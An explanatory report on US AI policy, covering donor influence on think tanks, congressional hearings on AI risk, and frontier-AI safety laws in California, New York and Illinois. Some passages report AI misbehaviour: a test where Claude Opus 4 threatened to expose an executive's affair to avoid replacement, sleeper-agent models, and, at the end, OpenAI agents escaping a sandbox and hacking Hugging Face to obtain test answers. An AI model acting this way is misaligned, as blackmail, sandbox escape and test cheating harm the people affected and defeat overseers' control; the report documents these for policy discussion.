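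The story helps explain why a donor might avoid organisations aligned with the other party even when he likes their work on AI. A conservative think tank also publishes on taxes, immigration and elections, and people may hold its funder responsible for all of it.

Alexander Berger, who leads Open Philanthropy, apologized to the grantees who had lost money. He acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks.

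### Did the restrictions polarise AI safety?

The harshest critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was so active in the Democratic Party.

Habryka thought the damage went well beyond the groups that lost grants. Policy organisations that depended on Open Philanthropy might avoid working with the right for fear of losing everything. With so much money involved, he thought, that incentive would turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Habryka was not a neutral witness, since Lightcone had lost funding from Open Philanthropy, and he admitted relying partly on hearsay.

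Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, confirmed part of the claim in a reply after the 2024 election. Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". But Muehlhauser said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka believed, and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-center projects to other donors. Good Ventures also continued to fund people who worked with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellows.

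Muehlhauser's main point was that millions of dollars, possibly tens of millions, were available for good proposals. His team had spent years looking for right-of-centre groups that could reduce catastrophic risk from AI, but had found few that met its standard.

Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do this work, and he blamed its earlier choices for that. He also thought other donors were too small to matter much, because Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly of his own team. Habryka accepted that the share might be substantially lower in AI policy.

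The grants to FAI count against the strongest form of Habryka's claim, since Good Ventures paid for AI policy work at a conservative think tank in 2023. They support the narrower version, because they ended just as Good Ventures was cutting back. Tallinn's grants are some evidence for Muehlhauser's view that a good conservative group could find money elsewhere. But FAI was already established and well connected, and someone deciding whether to start a conservative AI safety group in 2024 would have had more reason to worry about the largest funder's preferences.

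Habryka and Muehlhauser could both be right about what they saw. If people on the right expect to be refused, they will not apply, and Open Philanthropy's staff will find few good proposals from them. Grant databases cannot show whether this happened, because they record only successful applications.

Evidence that the restrictions polarised the whole field is weaker. Horizon's placements in Congress leaned Republican, and Republicans sponsored the chip bills that safety-focused groups supported. But the safety movement's dependence on Moskovitz made it easy for opponents such as Nvidia to attack. Their attacks would have been weaker if more of the movement's money had come from conservatives.

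In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy", case by case. Open Philanthropy did not regard this as a major change, because it was already directing more money from other donors. Moskovitz's apparent gift to FAI in 2026 is consistent with the new policy, although it came through the channel Tallinn usually uses.

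### Whether money changes positions

Samuel Hammond of FAI called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety a month before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to FAI. A grant of that size takes time to arrange, so Hammond may have known about it. Even so, the grant looks more like support for a view someone at FAI already held than payment for a new one.

Hammond's report on chip smuggling came out eight months after the exit grant, which shows that FAI did not need Good Ventures in order to continue. But because FAI also had Tallinn's support, the report does not show whether FAI's interest depended on having money from safety donors.

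FAI's rules also make it difficult for a donor to buy a position, because the think tank generally takes no institutional view and its staff may disagree with one another in public. It accepts money from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, whose views on regulation differ, so it could not satisfy all of them. FAI does not say whether any supporter has ever complained about its work or withdrawn support because of it.

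Open Philanthropy's grantees disagree with it too, as sceptical essays by some Horizon fellows show. Muehlhauser also shared examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies, to answer the suspicion that its ties to those companies kept people quiet. The list was a convenience sample and included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, so it is weak evidence of how common such criticism is. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy would work with its critics, but doubted that Good Ventures was as willing to.

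Some critics within the safety movement believed that Open Philanthropy's influence was the opposite of what Sacks alleged. They complained that it discouraged blunt warnings to policymakers about loss of control, and steered talent towards model testing and voluntary company safety frameworks. They drew mostly on private conversations, but they had no obvious reason to make the funder look more moderate than it was. If they were right, Open Philanthropy's money made the safety agenda less radical and more acceptable to companies and officials.

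The best-known dispute over a technology company's influence on a think tank involves Google and New America, a centre-left think tank. In 2017 New America parted with its Open Markets team, which studied monopolies, soon after the team's leader, Barry Lynn, praised a European fine against Google. New America had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues and denied that Google was the reason. Whatever the reason for the split, researchers elsewhere could conclude that criticizing a large donor is risky, and few would disclose that they had kept quiet because of it.

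On the available evidence, AI donors mostly fund people who already agree with them. This still gives donors considerable power over the debate, because their money can change which arguments reach Congress even if no analyst changes their mind. CSET could not have hired dozens of analysts without Open Philanthropy's money, and a congressional aide is more likely to hear from a full-time analyst than from someone who argues for the same view in their spare time.

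Safety donors may soon have much more to give. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote in September that the next round of money depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. They have not said how much will go to think tanks.

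This would make safety-focused groups more dependent on the industry they want to regulate. Rules strict enough to halt frontier AI development would probably lower the value of Anthropic's shares, leaving less money for the groups that asked for those rules. The older donors may have the same problem. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen to safety funding if the industry crashed. One person Chen consulted thought it might not matter, because in that case the money would be worth much less anyway.

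## Reports and congressional testimony

The analysts these donors support publish papers and testify at hearings, which creates a public record of how much they have discussed catastrophic risk.

### Counting papers and hearings

Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Index 2021 Report*, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, counted AI policy papers from 42 organisations in 2019 and 2020. The appendix gives the number of organisations as 36 but lists 42, which matches the main text. The list includes 27 think tanks, policy institutes and university centres, nine civil society groups and associations, and six companies and consultancies, such as Google and McKinsey. Papers, including blog posts and briefs, counted if they dealt with a specific AI policy issue and made clear recommendations.

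The researchers sorted the papers by primary and secondary topic, using a list of 17 topics. The most common primary topics were innovation and technology, international affairs and security, and industry and regulation. Ethics, fairness and privacy were mostly secondary topics.

None of the 17 topics was catastrophic risk. The nearest was "privacy, safety and security", whose keywords included "human control" alongside encryption, hacking and Europe's data protection law. A paper on losing control of a superintelligence could have been grouped with one on data breaches, so the count can't show how many papers dealt with catastrophe, though it suggests the researchers did not see enough of them to need a separate category. Their choice of organisations also mattered. They included CSET, CNAS, RAND, AI Now, Cato and Heritage, but left out MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and ITIF, which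 had argued about superintelligence in 2015 and 2016.

Journalists made rougher counts of hearings and meetings after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* counted eight more hearings and three Senate briefings in the months after OpenAI's Sam Altman testified in May 2023. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* found only three researchers, ethicists or advocates among those attending a Senate forum on AI that year. A stricter count would have excluded one of them, Jack Clark, because he co-founded Anthropic. Neither count measures how often catastrophic risk came up, and the hearings themselves are a more useful source for that.

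### How committees choose witnesses

A committee's chair belongs to the majority party and invites most of the witnesses, while the minority usually gets one. House rules also let the minority demand another day of hearings with its own witnesses. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), Democrats will retake Congress in 2027, which would let them choose most of the witnesses on AI.

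Committee staff generally know what witnesses think before inviting them. An invitation is therefore good evidence that a think tank has access, but weak evidence that it has changed anyone's mind. Members also use their few minutes of questions to put their own views on record. Adam Thierer, who moved from Mercatus to the R Street Institute, testified at at least three House hearings in 2025, starting with the science committee in April (R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*). Republicans ran the committees, and many of them already accepted his case against early regulation.

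Members of Congress can also hold private briefings. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders had arranged one for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. A private briefing may be more persuasive than a hearing because senators have no audience to perform for, but outsiders cannot easily check what the speakers said.

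### May 2025: state laws

On 21 May 2025 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard four witnesses on AI regulation. The R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* previewed the hearing and mentioned a single "witness for Democrats", evidently Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. The official record is the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026).

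| Witness and employer | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sean Heather, US Chamber of Commerce (business association) | European rules that burden American companies and spread to the states | Rules that encourage innovation and investment |
| Amba Kak, AI Now Institute (progressive think tank) | Chatbots that endanger children, scams, hidden systems that deny people care or benefits, and the power of large companies | Keep state laws and treat them as a minimum |
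| Adam Thierer, R Street Institute (free-market think tank) | Conflicting state and European rules that hold America back against China | A pause on state AI laws and a national framework |
| Marc Bhargava, General Catalyst (venture capital firm) | Premature rules that drive companies abroad, or harm to the public if there are no safeguards | A national framework, with audits and adversarial testing as industry practice |

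None of the four mentioned loss of control in their opening statements.

Thierer and Kak disagreed about whether existing law was enough. Thierer argued that consumer protection and civil rights laws already covered harm from AI, and that more than 1,000 AI bills, many modelled on Europe's approach, would confuse small companies. Kak replied that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and that some harms cannot be put right. She also said about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes, which makes the total a poor guide to how much regulation developers faced.

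Kak cited an automated system that had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and another that had falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of benefit fraud. These cases support her point that a remedy can come too late. But state agencies were using both systems, so the examples fit poorly with her wish to rely on the states for protection.

The committee's Republicans had already approved the pause on state laws a week before the hearing, over Democratic objections.

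Organisations without a witness could still submit documents. The subcommittee added more than 30 letters, statements and articles to the record, including material from the Center for American Progress, the Open Markets Institute and Encode, one of the advocacy groups that Jaan Tallinn funds. Submitting a document is an easy way to get an argument on record, but members cannot question the organisation about it and may never read it.

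### June 2025: China and loss of control

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on 25 June 2025. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is mostly about chips, energy and competition, but members of both parties also asked about losing control of AI.

Thomas Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. He worried that China would overtake the United States, either because Americans slowed down out of fear or because they let China keep taking their technology. He wanted better protection of data, export controls, and more government demand for AI in defence and the economy.

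Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, represented the AI Policy Network, a safety-focused advocacy group. He told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another "against time" to prepare for superintelligence, which people might be unable to control. Beall asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test models for loss of control and for use as weapons. He also wanted the United States to hold narrow talks with Beijing about mutually verifiable safeguards if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

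Jack Clark testified for Anthropic. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) warned of misuse and of accidents, in which a system acts in ways its makers did not intend. As an example of an accident, he described an experiment with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Researchers gave the model a role at a fictional company and access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this behavior outside an extreme experiment.

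Clark asked for stronger chip controls, more money for CAISI to test models, and faster use of AI by federal agencies. Chip controls and government purchases would also help Anthropic commercially. In his written statement, he asked for quicker procurement and described the models Anthropic was already supplying to intelligence agencies.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AI that matches or exceeds human abilities to follow human values and the law. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether the blackmail experiment should worry him. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said that such "sleeper agents" were very hard to detect and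 that Anthropic's research had shown they were possible, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that carry out their own research and development. Clark answered that nobody would want to let a model that occasionally attempts blackmail design its successor. Beall called such self-directed research the "red line" where the danger starts, and Moran agreed. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems and whether an independent AI could emerge that every country would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers.

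These questions suggest that hawkish politicians were more open to the subject than hawkish think tanks. Mahnken did not discuss it. On Chinese AI, he worried that commanders would trust algorithms too much and start a war they could not win. Clark told Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, that there was so far no trade-off between safety and speed, comparing safety research to the seat belts and airbags that help sell cars. Mahnken answered "absolutely" when Johnson then asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down.

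Clark also made the danger easier for the committee to accept by describing it as one that Americans could manage at home but not in China. Like the safety advocates' case for chip controls, this argument appeals to hawks, who can accept it without worrying about American models.

Think tanks and their donors can affect a hearing without being there. Beall cited an estimate by CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips to China in the previous year, and he used the figure again when the chairman asked about tracking chips. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic handled possible conflicts of interest, given that members of its team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. Clark did not answer her question, saying instead that the company's goal was to win the race and make reliable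 technology.

### September 2026: "Rogue AI"

Concern about loss of control continued to spread among Republicans. In April 2026, Eli Crane of Arizona asked experts at a quiet gathering of lawmakers whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", according to an article on Representative Min's website. Beall was again among the experts.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 September, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on "Rogue AI". Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined.

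Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project and used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, testified to the Senate. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to automate AI research, and gave about even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028. He said that about a thousand agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, and that a company with automated research would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger. People would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening, he said.

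Hawley proposed liability, which he summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told him that existing laws might offer some ways to impose it. Senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

The choice of witnesses had changed along with the subject. The two 2025 hearings had American leadership in their titles, and three of their seven witnesses came from think tanks. At a later China committee hearing on the theft of American AI, all three witnesses came from think tanks, namely Brookings, the Silverado Policy Accelerator and the America First Policy Institute (Carson, in *Transcript of Representative André Carson’s Opening Statement*). Hawley wanted people who could explain how a frontier company worked and who should pay when its systems caused damage. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and, unlike Clark, was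 not there to represent a developer.

### From testimony to bills

Biden's executive order is the closest the government has come to doing what a think tank witness asked for, in this case in RAND's 2023 testimony. No later law or bill matches testimony from the 2025 hearings as closely.

Beall's request for classified testing may not have influenced Trump's testing order, which came a year later, in June 2026. The order included a classified measure of AI's cyber abilities, as a subcommittee chair noted in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, but Beall had asked for tests of loss of control as well as weaponization. By the time of the order, AI hacking had also given the White House its own reason to act.

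Beall also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through cloud services. Moran repeated the recommendation later in the hearing, and this year's defence package contains limits on remote access. Members had already introduced the act in the previous Congress, but testimony can still help an existing bill by reminding members of it.

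Support for federal testing was broader. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 that NIST and CAISI should oversee the safety of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. His condition was that federal law should override state rules for those models. With his testimony, a free-market think tank, a safety-focused advocacy group and a frontier developer had all told Congress that the federal government should have a role in the safety of advanced models.

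Three bills before Congress in December 2026 go further than any of these witnesses did. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. In June 2025, Representative Ro Khanna asked Clark whether outside checks should be compulsory for some high-risk uses. Clark said it was too early because nobody had yet agreed on the tests.

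None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which puts them closer to Kak's position than to Thierer's. Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, was at the May 2025 hearing where Kak testified, but she had attacked the pause on state laws in her opening remarks, before Kak spoke.

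## California's frontier AI bills and their successors in New York and Illinois

Kak had testified that Congress should let the states keep legislating on AI. Within fourteen months, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. All three laws descend from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

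### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The operations threshold matches the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, which RAND had probably helped set, but the bill attached much heavier duties to it. The bill's definition of a large computing cluster also matches the order's, including the minimum network speed between machines.

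The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to:

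- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut down the training promptly, along with every copy of the model under its control;
- write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, publish a redacted version, and show the full one to the state attorney general on request.

The developer would not have been allowed to release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From January 2026, it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. Cloud companies would have had to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and a new state board would have approved changes to the definition of such models.

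The bill would have let the attorney general hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Earlier versions capped the penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

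Wiener softened the bill's central duty twice. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed in April required developers to certify before training began, under penalty of perjury, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. By June they had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final bill required "reasonable care", the standard used in negligence law. According to Bustamante, who followed the bill for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the amendments of 15 August responded to industry advice. They removed the perjury penalty and a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division.

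### Sponsors and opponents

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, now called Encode, which began as a youth movement on AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with economic power. The bill therefore had safety-focused and progressive backing from the start, and labour organisations also supported it.

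Most of the organised opposition to the bill came from business, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) counted 165 companies and organisations that registered against it. Free-market think tanks supplied arguments against the bill, including pieces by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Dean Ball, then at Mercatus.

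The fight did not follow party lines. The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, and some of its most prominent opponents were Democrats. They included eight of California's members of Congress, who wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local.

### Open models and startups

Opponents' best argument concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download, change and run. The June version of the bill treated a modified copy as a "derivative" of the original model unless someone had retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and it required the original developer to guard against harm from derivatives (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). But other people can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computation. A cautious company might therefore have stopped publishing its best models,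 which would have hurt the academics and small companies that build on them.

The committee replied that the shutdown duty covered only models that developers still controlled, so nobody would download a model with a kill switch. That answered a common complaint but did not address the problem of derivative models. A better reply is that the bill restricted a release only when the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, and it did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. If an openly released model would help someone build a biological weapon, the fact that nobody can recall it is a reason for more caution. The disagreement was therefore partly about how soon models would be that dangerous. In 2024, those who thought it would take a long time had more to lose from the bill than they expected to gain.

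The complaint about startups was weaker, because few startups spend $100 million on computing power to train one model, and only the legislature could have lowered that figure. The final bill also exempted companies that spent less than $10 million on retraining someone else's model. Startups could have suffered indirectly by losing access to open models, but that concern was already part of the open-model argument. In its statement on the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce said that the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's place as the centre of the industry at "tremendous risk" (CalChamber 2024).

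Another objection was that nobody had agreed on tests that could show a model was safe, so developers would not have known what "reasonable care" required. This was a serious problem for the April version, which asked developers to rule out the abilities of a model that did not exist yet, but less serious for the final bill, because courts often have to decide what care is reasonable in a new field. The committee noted that the leading developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. Its members also had a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, which was an argument for requiring the assessments by law.

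### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

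He rejected two arguments that free-market critics often make, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, responded to Newsom's veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that the "safeguards and policies" Newsom described mostly meant having, publishing and following a safety policy.

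Newsom's objection to regulating models by size is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which also applies only to the largest models and places its main duties on the richest companies. If small models can be equally dangerous, the remedy is a broader law. The industry's opposition probably explains the veto better. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His request for more evidence had more effect than his objection about size, because he asked a group of experts to supply it.

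### The expert report

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a centrist foreign policy think tank. Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Chayes was a computer scientist at Berkeley. The writers also included Deborah Raji, who had warned in 2023 that Congress might neglect bias and privacy in favour of distant risks.

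The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in March 2025, took public comments and issued the final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The report takes no position on any bill. Its guiding phrase is "trust but verify". The group argues that companies know the most about their own models, so the state should let them design their safety practices, but should also make them disclose those practices and give outsiders a way to check.

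Requiring disclosure was a way around the dispute over SB 1047, in which opponents said there was too little evidence to regulate and supporters said that waiting for evidence was dangerous. A disclosure law produces evidence while it is in force, and legislators can use that evidence to write stricter rules later or decide that they are unnecessary. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the next bill, called this "evidence-generating policy".

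### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced that bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, both carried over from SB 1047. He added the duties on safety plans and incidents in July, after the report came out. A press release from his office linked the bill to the report, but also described the bill as putting the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

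| Subject | Expert report | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers disclose how they test and secure models and manage risk | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; they may redact trade secrets, and the state has no power to review the redactions |
| Incident reports | Developers must report, and users may | Developers tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
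| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report risks in good faith, even if the company has broken no law | Protects employees with responsibility for critical safety risks; excludes contractors |
| Thresholds | Combine computation with other measures and keep them up to date | Training above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Outside assessment | Independent assessors, with legal protection for their work | Not required |

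The law follows the report closely on transparency and thresholds, partly on incidents, and least on outside assessment. The bill moved further from the report late in the legislative process. The San Francisco Public Press found that the bill was strongest in July. An Assembly committee weakened it on 29 August after closed discussions, and it underwent dozens more changes by 5 September.

Those changes removed independent audits, one of the report's main recommendations, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The July draft had required companies to report the theft of a model's weights, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed among the reporting triggers that California and New York then shared. The final text required them to report it only if somebody died or was injured. Woodside explained that the theft itself is dangerous because whoever has full control of a model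 can train away its safeguards.

Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed whom the law protects. The law does not protect a contractor who tests models for a frontier developer, or an engineer who discovers a danger but is not responsible for safety.

A late change broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophe. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Wiener where the 100 had come from. In the final text, the threshold is more than 50. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later said that they "had to pick a number".

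Nobody has claimed responsibility for the deletions. Mebust said the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet. When the Public Press asked who had made particular edits and why, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

SB 53 also left out several parts of SB 1047 that were never in the July draft, including the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the checks on cloud customers and the state board. SB 1047 would have set a standard of care for developers, whereas SB 53 mostly holds them to promises they write themselves. The final law does go beyond existing practice in one respect, by requiring companies to send the state regular summaries of risk assessments of models they use only internally. It does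 not require them to publish the summaries, and Carnegie noted in July 2025 that no major developer published such assessments.

### Who changed position

Anthropic was the first major AI developer to move toward supporting the bills. It asked for changes to SB 1047, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. It endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. That bill was easier for Anthropic to support because the company already published its own safety framework.

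OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In 2025 it asked Newsom to treat any company that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with California's rules too. By June 2026 it wanted Congress to adopt much of the states' approach. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says the rules should concentrate on the gravest risks and spare startups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists third-party audits and comparable transparency reports among the most important parts of OpenAI's plan. The plan would also have benefited the company by replacing the state laws with a federal one.

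Free-market think tanks are now divided. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse California, New York, Illinois and Colorado of imposing their worries on the rest of the country. But the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is close to the expert report's argument. A free-market analyst can accept mandatory transparency because it lets companies choose their own methods.

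Safety advocates had to decide whether to accept a weaker law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. It would have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's narrow whistleblower protection makes the tips less dependable. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

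### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators began with a stricter bill than California's. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The bill set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and let state officials read most of what companies had redacted from their safety plans. It also required companies to report incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

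Its list of incidents closely resembles the one in SB 1047, which includes a model acting without a user's request and the theft or "escape" of its weights, so some of the vetoed bill's language survived in another state. The resemblance also suggests that the same community of advocates and legislative staff worked on both bills, although it does not show who drafted them. The Future of Life Institute's Alexandra Tsalidis preferred New York's approach and called the theft of weights a "huge, huge red flag".

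Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how the amendment, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. The amendment lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million for each violation in California. The law takes effect in January 2027.

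Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the text to the California and New York laws. The law takes effect in January 2027, and large developers will have to hire independent auditors every year from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing what they find. Unlike New York's law, which has no whistleblower provisions, SB 315 also requires companies to run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, give employees who use it monthly updates, and report to their directors every quarter.

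The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether a company complies with its own framework. A company that promises little could therefore pass easily. But an outside auditor with access to internal records may discover that a company skipped a test it promised to run, which readers of a published framework could not find out.

The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to NBC News figures cited by the website anintent. Democrats hold 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 32 Republicans must have voted for it. This is stronger evidence of bipartisan support than anything in New York or California, though legislators may vote for a popular bill that they expect to pass anyway.

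Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that California alone was enough to set a national standard, because most major developers operate there and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a growing consensus, in the states and abroad, that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks. Legislators in some Republican states have proposed similar bills, and the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that overriding state laws generally requires an act of Congress.

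Advocacy groups were more directly involved in these bills than any think tank. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, which is good evidence that they helped shape those bills. The New York and Illinois bills share wording with the California texts, which is clearer evidence of influence from those texts than from any one organisation.

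### The first serious incident

California's law took effect in January 2026, but it did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation, and that nobody suffered the kind of injury that would have made the incident reportable.

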